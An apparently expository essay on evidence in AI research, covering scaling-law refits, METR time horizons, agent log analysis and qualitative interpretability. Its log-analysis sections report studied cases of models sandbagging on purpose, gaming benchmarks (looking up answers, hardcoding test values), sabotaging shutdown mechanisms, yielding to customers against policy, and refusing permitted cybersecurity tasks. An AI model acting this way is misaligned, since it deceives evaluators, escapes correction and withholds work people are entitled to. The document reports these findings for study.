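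Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and got an exponent of about 0.5, which means that with ten times the computing power, both model size and training data should grow 3.2 times. They tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Both groups had found smooth, tight trends, so a good fit within the measured range was not enough to show which trend would hold beyond it.

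Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the way Kaplan's group had scheduled the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's exponent and then removed the difference one correction at a time. They counted the computation in the network's last layer, shortened a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and tuned the training settings separately for each size. Changing the learning-rate schedule turned out not to be essential. Omitting the last layer and using too long a warm-up had affected small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

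The Chinchilla paper also contained a fitting error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and only the third used the formula above. Its published constants give an exponent of 0.28/0.62, or 0.45. For Gopher's budget, this method gave a best model size of about 40 billion parameters, while the other two gave more than 60 billion. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered about 240 data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. These values give an exponent of 0.51, which agrees with the other two methods. They also noticed that the original confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team traced the error to a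 fitting program that had stopped too early.

For the model with 1 billion parameters, the old constants predict a loss of 2.58 and the new ones 2.53, but the old constants put the data penalty at 0.54 and the new ones at 0.36. Constants in a fitted formula can partly compensate for one another, so the formula can predict the total loss almost correctly while dividing it wrongly among its causes. A developer needs that division to choose between more parameters and more text.

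### From loss to particular tasks

People usually want to know whether a larger model will do arithmetic or write working code, rather than what its loss will be. The average loss can hide this for the same reason that average accuracy hid the effect on negation in the film reviews. Suppose the digits of worked sums make up a thousandth of a text collection, and a model's loss on those digits falls from 3 to 1. That could be the difference between guessing and mostly getting them right, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.002, compared with the change of 0.07 from doubling the model in the earlier example.

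Researchers have tried to predict accuracy on a task in two steps, first predicting the loss from the training budget and then the accuracy from the loss. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing data and found a predictable relation between loss and accuracy for only 39 per cent of the tasks. On others, accuracy rose erratically, got worse, or stayed flat and then jumped. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

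Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted accuracy directly to the training budget, without first predicting the loss. Using models of up to 17 billion parameters, they found that a simple power law described accuracy on several popular benchmarks well as long as the ratio of data to parameters stayed fixed. They reported that their predictions for larger models were more accurate than those of the two-step method, in which the errors of each step add up.

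These results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues held the recipe constant and chose common benchmarks. A developer extending its own series of models can therefore have some confidence in such a forecast. Comparisons across developers are less reliable because of the differences in preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Scaling laws have admirers on both sides of the dispute about evidence, including Olah and Jermyn, who defend qualitative research. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) draws on them to argue that a theory it calls "learning mechanics" is emerging. This theory would describe coarse aggregate statistics of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute.

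Simon and colleagues take physics as their example. Nobody follows every molecule in a gas, but the law PV = nRT relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Boyle, Kepler and Hooke found regularities in measurements long before anyone could derive them from deeper principles, and Simon and colleagues expect the same to happen with scaling laws. Neural networks are also easier to study than most natural systems, because researchers know the exact rule that updates the parameters and can record every parameter, activation and loss. They are still hard to understand because billions of parts interact, but physicists have often dealt with this kind of problem by averaging.

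The edge of stability is probably the best example of a regularity in aggregate measurements that has an explanation. Suppose a network has one parameter, x, and its loss is ½sx². The sharpness, s, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. The gradient is sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, then 1 − ηs is below −1, and each step moves x to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. With a learning rate of 0.02, this happens when the sharpness exceeds 100.

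Real networks have many parameters, but the sharpest direction behaves in a similar way. When researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training images at every step, the sharpness rose to near 2/η and stayed there. Later work explained that training did not break down because the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. This theory predicts the level at which the sharpness settles and how that level changes with the learning rate. It explains the plateau better than the rise, which researchers have proved only for simplified networks.

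Scaling laws do not meet this standard yet. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponents. Candidate explanations are based on the geometry of the data, the way networks pack features together, or the unequal frequency of the many skills that make up a task. All of them predict a power law, so adding more models to the curve cannot show which is right. A better test would be to calculate an exponent from properties of the data and the network before training, but no theory can do this reliably in realistic settings.

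Simon and colleagues also caution that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, or seem to follow none until someone plots them against the right variable. Searching for that variable is legitimate, but someone who tries enough pairs of axes will find a straight line by chance. A law found this way needs to be tested on networks that weren't used to find it.

### Objections to learning mechanics

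This work has produced few practical results so far, and most of it explains regularities that experimenters already knew. The main exception is the maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for changing training settings as a network gets wider. With ordinary settings the best learning rate falls as width increases, but under these rules it stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore find it on a small network, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a large one. However, they could also have found such rules by trial and error or with rough arguments about simple models.

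A more basic objection is that learning mechanics does not explain what any particular network has learned. Two networks could have the same size, loss and sharpness, yet handle negation with entirely different computations. A law that holds for all models would be little help to someone checking one of them for a dangerous behaviour.

Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. In their view, laws about training are too low-level to answer questions about meaning, while interpretability is still mostly qualitative because meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically. They think learning mechanics and interpretability can help each other. Interpretability researchers find phenomena that need explaining, and theorists can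 work out when common assumptions hold, such as that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. This answers the objection if the aim is a theory of some important aspects of deep learning, which is a narrower aim than the paper's title suggests.

Simon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that decades of theory have produced little. They argue that the systems worth explaining are recent and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Other critics object that the theory covers only primitive networks. Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of single components can be useful before anyone has a theory of a whole language model, and the rules for network width support this. Others say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues think it needs both. Their least convincing reply is to people who expect AI to work out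 the theory before humans do, because it rests partly on a forecast that AI is unlikely to do this alone. They add that human oversight of AI would need a theory that people can understand.

### METR's time-horizon plot

The most disputed trend plot in the field measures task length rather than loss. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. Length here means the time the task takes a skilled person, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for four hours.

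METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half) and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. For p to be 0.8, (t/h)^β must be a quarter, so β is about 0.6. With that β, doubling a task from 12 hours to 24 lowers the predicted success rate only from 50 to 40 per cent. A small error in the success rate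 can therefore move the 50 per cent horizon by hours, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The 50 per cent success rate also averages over very different cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to give it one of these tasks would want to know which group it belongs to.

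### Few tasks and a fitted curve

Many criticisms concern the small number of tasks behind each point. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only six samples covered the range from two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People have been timed on only five of those 31. The revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

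The fitted curve can also be misleading. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and without them it was steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the 50 per cent horizon to about 7 hours. Anthropic, which developed the model, told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR attributed the change mainly to a handful of optimization problems that the model happened to do well on.

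Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the unit of measurement. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from data on 26 models instead of assuming it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold and look equal on the plot. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. The uneven scale is a problem of construct validity, and more tasks of the same kind would not fix it. It does not refute the exponential growth in time horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge.

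### METR's defence of the trend

METR concedes much of this. In a January note, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that people overrate the precision of the horizons, and admitted having no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 (METR, 2026). The defence is that the rate of growth matters most and that errors in single horizons barely affect it.

Arithmetic suggests that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time over long periods. If every human time is too high by the same factor, all the points move up together and the slope stays the same. If only the times for the longest tasks are too high, by a factor of two, correcting them removes one doubling from the range. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so this lengthens the doubling time by only 8 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check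 of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look too short and change the doubling time.

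Over shorter periods the trend is less secure. METR published these doubling times for the two versions of its suite:

| Models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figures agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. For the period since 2023, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, which is more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. The choice of period matters even more. Extrapolating from the models since 2024 gives growth more than twice as fast as extrapolating from the whole series, and the plot does not show which rate will continue.

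### The November 2026 version

By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the suite to measure. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of about 17 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

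METR's original extrapolation predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is about two doublings from a horizon of one 40-hour week. This growth would take a little over seven months at the recent rate, and just over fourteen at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. The straight line was therefore a useful guide to the direction of progress but underestimated the speed.

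Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two open-ended tasks on which models did less well. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on open-ended tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Because these ratings depend on human judgement, METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

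A program can check the answers to METR's main tasks, so developers can also train models on tasks like them. Real work often depends on knowing a project's history or dealing with other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons that forecasters inferred from models' other benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, the forecasters' horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

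METR had already warned that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, so a large gap is not surprising in itself. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant gap would not change the doubling time. If the gap keeps widening, the growth rate on METR's tasks cannot be used to estimate the growth rate on real work, but four months of data from one company are too little to show that it will.

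## Reading individual runs and errors

METR's time horizons and most benchmarks for AI agents start from a record of which runs passed and which failed. An agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, searching the web, writing code and correcting its own mistakes, but the score records only whether the run passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that such a score cannot show how an agent succeeded or why it failed. They conclude that log analysis is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation, but not sufficient.

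A log records an agent's run from its instructions to its final grade, including what the model wrote, the commands it sent to other software and the results. Many logs also include the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Some of the instructions come from the scaffold, the set of prompts, tools and control programs that turns a language model into an agent. The same model can do much better or worse with a different scaffold, so a failed run does not always mean that the model lacks the ability.

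### From a score to safe deployment

A company that deploys an agent because of its benchmark score makes three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the agent will use that ability safely.

A score may overstate or understate a model's ability. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, some agents found the fix in the project's version history. On HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, a scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 per cent. A model may also fail on purpose. In a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a good result in physics would count against it, and wrote that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Kirgis and colleagues call the link between score and ability internal validity, but they mean something close to construct validity.

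Even an accurate score may not predict usefulness. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass, often because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's standards. A benchmark can also understate what an agent can do in practice. In one set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million, so a test with a smaller budget stops agents that would have got further. Its score is correct as a measure of performance under that budget, but misrepresents the model's general ability.

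Third, readers can't infer from a score how much harm an agent did. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the project. Airline agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Scores can also hide problems in successful runs, because an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it.

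### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their argument on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings in a database and must follow a written policy. They examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all using the same simple scaffold.

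The usual measure is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. If an agent makes n attempts and succeeds in c of them, the estimate is the number of ways to choose five successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any five:

pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task has a success rate of 80 per cent, but only 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, or 22 per cent, contain only successes. The agent's score is the average of the latter percentage over all the tasks.

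The researchers first looked for tasks on which fewer than 5 per cent of all attempts succeeded, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones, which may mean the answer key is faulty. They then used two language models to assess whether each failed run should have passed, based on its instructions, log and answer key. The researchers also checked every task themselves and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a tool for upgrading a seat that changed only the price.

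When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. If all tasks count equally, the average on the excluded half must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6 per cent. Either faulty answer keys or very hard tasks would produce such a low figure, and removing tasks with very low success rates always raises an average. The researchers had also used low success rates to decide where to look for flaws. The evidence that the tasks were flawed therefore comes from the description of each fault, which other people can check, and not from the higher average. A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, 20 of which were also on the new list. The two reviews agreed on 41 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

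The second part of the study examined the 13 of the 25 sound tasks in which the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A language model searched the logs for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. Kirgis and colleagues also predict that some models would probably fail catastrophically with hostile customers. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are weak evidence for that prediction, but they do show that models with equal scores can fail in different ways.

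### Shortcuts found in logs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total at a cost of about $40,000. They had a language model search the logs from four of the benchmarks for particular behaviours. AssistantBench asks agents to find information on the web, and in eight cases an agent found the benchmark's own answers online instead. On two scientific programming benchmarks, agents wrote plausible values into their code to pass the tests. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

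Reading the logs also revealed a mistake in the experiment. The researchers had tested τ-Bench with a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository, which shows the agent a few worked examples. Some of those examples were real test questions, and in the averages this leak would have looked like good performance. The researchers discarded all of these runs, which had cost about $1,000.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, searched logs that it had collected for earlier evaluations. It found these successful shortcuts:

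| Benchmark | Intended task | Shortcut | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Find a secret string by exploiting software | Finding a published solution online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Repair a bug | Reading a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Repair a bug | Passing the tests without a real repair | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Attack a server through a known flaw | Causing the same effect another way | Several models, often on the same tasks |

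In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to use a flaw to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

How much such shortcuts affect a comparison depends on the size of the test. Five tasks out of 498 change the score by one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about two points for a test of that length. On a test with 15 tasks, a single loophole changes the score by almost seven points. Even if the run barely affects the average, it is not evidence that GPT-4o can exploit that particular flaw.

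CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in its Cybench data tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. These attempts do not affect the score, but they are useful for understanding how a model behaves when it is stuck. People confirmed each successful case, but the search may have missed others, so the true counts may be higher.

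### Refusals and missing software

Reading logs can also reveal that a model did badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. For the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is a serious error. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that an agent may fail because it refuses the task or cannot use its tools properly. The institute studied 6,390 runs, in which nine anonymized models made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks.

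One model, B4, had an odd distribution of log lengths, and the researchers used this summary statistic to choose which logs to read. About 30 per cent of B4's logs were roughly 800 messages long, and in these, 95 per cent of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

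Other models started a task and then gave up. One wrote to its "dearest friend" that the obstacle appeared insurmountable. These resignation messages were long and tended to come when the model had stopped using its tools. The newest model from each developer rarely gave up, and each solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once. Some of the progress between older and newer models may therefore come from giving up less often. We don't know how much, because the researchers did not fix the refusals and rerun the tests.

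Transluce, a research organization that makes a log-reading tool called Docent, examined logs of GPT-4o's runs on InterCode, a cybersecurity benchmark, and found that the model was calling software packages that were not installed. After Transluce added the packages, the model's score rose from 68.6 to 78 per cent. Transluce thus used the logs to identify a possible cause of failure and the average score to measure the effect of fixing it.

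Without such an experiment, it is easy to read too much into patterns in logs. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle such as a crashing browser in 56 per cent of failed runs and only 2 per cent of successful ones. Removing the obstacles might not have rescued the failed runs, because, as the researchers acknowledge, the agent might then have made another mistake. To find out, they would have to save the state of each run at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they could not afford. The same caution applies to CORE-Bench, where 29 per cent of runs succeeded if the agent corrected one of its own errors and 10 per cent if it did not. Self-correction may help, or agents may find it easier to correct themselves on tasks that are already easy.

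### Building and checking a scanner

Thousands of logs, many over 10,000 words long, are too much for people to read, so researchers build scanners, which are programs that search logs for a chosen behaviour. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains the process by building a scanner that detects refusals on Cybench.

They first asked whether the agents' unexpectedly low scores reflected a lack of ability, and read some of the logs themselves. Several agents had refused to perform key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They recommend sampling both passes and failures, along with oddities such as very quick successes, which may be shortcuts.

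The researchers therefore wrote instructions for a language model to sort whole logs by whether the agent tried in earnest, refused at first but made progress, avoided the task without openly refusing, or refused throughout. In early trials, the scanner sometimes started working on the cybersecurity task instead of grading the log, and the researchers had to clarify the instructions. Scanners also sometimes report things that are not in the log, so it helps to require them to cite the relevant passage. Long logs cause trouble too, and UK AISI got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time. Newer tools combine the two kinds of search. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a system in which fixed queries filter and count the logs and a language model judges what they contain.

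To check a scanner, people label a sample of logs, ideally without seeing the scanner's labels, and compare the results. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. In the τ-Bench study, Kirgis and colleagues used their own list of 25 flawed tasks as the standard:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
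| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, so relying on it alone would have meant throwing out almost half of the sound tasks. The researchers' verdicts, used as the standard, are also imperfect. The researchers had the language models' verdicts before they made their own, which may have increased the agreement.

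High agreement with human labels shows that a language model can apply a definition, but the definition itself may be too narrow. On 400 samples, the refusal scanner's labels matched the human ones 99 per cent of the time. While reviewing these results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents had given up by claiming that their tasks were unsolvable, and they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

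Recall is especially hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and a person checks 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. All 50 of the flagged runs checked contain the behaviour, and so does one of the unflagged runs. The 50 unflagged runs represent 9,900, so one miss suggests about 198 misses in all, compared with 100 correct detections. The estimated recall is therefore about a third, although the scanner caught 98 per cent of the cases in the sample (50 of 51). The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on a single run. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, because false negatives are much harder to find in long logs. Precision was between 87 and 100 per cent on samples of 31 to 49 runs.

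How much a scanner's errors matter depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, so a scanner that raises many false alarms does little harm if people check them. Researchers need to know the scanner's false positive and false negative rates if they want to estimate how often the deletions happen, or whether a behaviour makes success more likely.

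### Whether log analysis is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks won't remove the need to read logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. They accept that, in theory, logs would be unnecessary if the answer keys were right and agents had no way to cheat, since a pass would then show that the agent had done the task as intended. The record so far supports their argument, as CVE-Bench's developers closed several loopholes only after models had found ways to use them.

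Their main example gives weaker support to the claim that reading runs is "necessary". A careful reviewer could have found many of the faults in τ-Bench by comparing the answer key with the policy, without reading any runs, and the first clue was a set of success rates. Their case is stronger for shortcuts, such as agents looking up answers online. An evaluator could measure the effect of these lookups by cutting off internet access and comparing averages, but would first need a reason to suspect them.

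Finding an unexpected route to the answer can fairly be counted as real ability, as others argue, if the same route will be available in practice. Copying a fix from a later version of the code does not predict success at work, because that version does not exist yet when a programmer repairs a new bug.

A more practical complaint is that automated scanners, like automated graders, make mistakes, cost money and may need yet another evaluator to check them. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognizing a behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. It's also cheaper, because an agent reprocesses its growing history at every step, while a scanner needs to read the log only a few times. UK AISI paid about £30 to search 90 failed runs for one kind of statement. At that rate, searching all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 for each kind. This answers the complaint about cost fairly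 well, but the errors are more serious, since GPT-5's mistakes on τ-Bench would have changed which tasks counted.

### Selected examples

Readers could suspect that somebody had picked the six film reviews at the start of this dispute, and they have even more reason to suspect this of examples from logs. With thousands of long runs to choose from, a researcher can find an example of almost anything. Dubois and colleagues advise using examples only to illustrate a finding and basing conclusions on statistics for the whole set. CAISI came close to this by publishing counts for each model and task. The catalogue of threats that Kirgis and colleagues assembled consists mostly of single incidents from other studies, so it shows that each kind of failure happens but, for most kinds, not how often.

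Selection can also occur when a developer decides which examples to make public. In its October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR said that examples absent from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Kirgis and colleagues propose that developers give independent evaluators controlled access to logs that they cannot publish because of privacy or trade secrets.

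### Written reasoning and the shutdown experiment

Logs are most reliable as records of actions, such as an agent downloading a solution and submitting it. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not reflect what caused the action. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the right answer to every example question was option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote reasoning that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. A log may also contain little reasoning. In the UK AISI study, one developer's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

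Researchers can still draw hypotheses from a model's written reasoning and test them. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had given models a simple task and told them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model seemed to treat the task as its main goal and to be trying to complete it. The team then changed the prompt to say that complying with the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared.

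The experiment gives good evidence that Gemini's resistance depended on how the instructions ranked the two demands. It's less clear that this explains resistance in other models. Palisade's original report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. They were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Confusion about priorities does not easily explain this, because developers usually train models to give the system prompt more weight.

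People also disagree about what the Gemini result means. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter suggests that the model may recognize that avoiding shutdown would serve many goals, but not consider this a strong enough reason to disobey an explicit order. If so, a clear order would also end the resistance, so changing the prompt cannot distinguish this explanation from confusion about the instructions. A reply distinguishes a narrow motive to stay on until the present task is finished from a general tendency to seek survival whatever the task, and argues that the experiment provides little evidence for the general tendency. The experiment also provides little evidence against that tendency. Giving the model no unfinished task tests for it more directly, because the narrow motive would then give the model no reason to resist.

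## Observations made by looking inside a network

A log records what an agent did and wrote, but not the computations behind it. Researchers who study those computations often report what they see, for example with a picture of a network's weights (the parameters on the connections between its units) or a list of the inputs that activate one unit most strongly. Reviewers who are used to benchmark tables tend to find such evidence anecdotal. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defend it in a short 2024 essay, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*.

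### Olah and Jermyn's argument

Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is still at the stage of observation, as biology was when cells were discovered. Biologists discovered cells by looking at them, and counting white blood cells became a tool of cancer research many decades later. Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed that "feature" is a useful concept, but most of them trained in mature fields and brought habits suited to those fields.

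One of these habits is to design an experiment to decide between two hypotheses. That works when one of them is probably right. A gravitational-wave experiment can compare general relativity with a named rival, because physicists can calculate a quantity for which the two theories predict different values. Physicists in the 1800s could not have learned why the sun shines by comparing the hypotheses they had, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. A summary statistic can help researchers choose between a few known hypotheses, but it contains too little information to suggest a new one. An accuracy percentage reported to one decimal place can take only 1,001 values, and a network could handle negation in a great many ways that would produce the same value.

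Their second point is about construct validity. Some interpretability researchers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it carefully, with many runs and error bars. That care doesn't help if the metric doesn't track the property. Olah and Jermyn call such work "Cargo-Cult Science", after Richard Feynman's phrase for research that has the form of science without the substance.

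Olah and Jermyn also offer an explanation for why summary statistics are popular. Line plots are easy to reuse and every scientist can read them, but they need data reduced to single numbers. Researchers who want to show thousands of features have to build their own software, much as early chemists made their own glassware. Numbers are also defensible, because someone who presents data in a standard format is, at worst, "still doing science". Olah and Jermyn offer no data for this claim about scientific culture, but it fits the example of the reviewer who responded to six film reviews by asking for an average over 10,000.

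They still recommend measurement where it is appropriate. The argument about unknown hypotheses gives good reason to inspect a network for ideas, but much less reason to believe the ideas found that way.

### The tanh penalty

Olah and Jermyn's example of a misleading metric comes from their own team's work on sparse autoencoders. Training usually keeps the number of active features small by adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to each feature's activation. As a side effect, the penalty also shrinks the activations of features that stay active. Suppose a feature's activation should be x and the autoencoder sets it to a. The loss is then (x − a)² for the error plus a for the penalty, and the total is lowest at a = x − ½. An activation that should be 0.5 becomes 0, as intended, but one that should be 5 shrinks to 4.5.

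Replacing the penalty a with tanh(a) should fix this. The function tanh(a) is close to a when a is near zero, then levels off at 1. The activation of 0.5 still becomes 0, but at 5 the slope of the penalty is less than 0.0002, so the penalty barely shrinks that activation.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that Jermyn and three colleagues tried a penalty of this form. They measured the average number of features active at once and how much of the network's performance survives when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activations. The new autoencoders offered a better trade-off between these two standard metrics, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers inspected the features, they found them much harder to interpret, apparently because many more were active very often, some on over 10 per cent of inputs. The first metric could not reveal this, because an average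 of 50 active features is the same whether 5,000 features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs or 250 are each active on 20 per cent. Varying the settings did not help, and the team dropped the idea.

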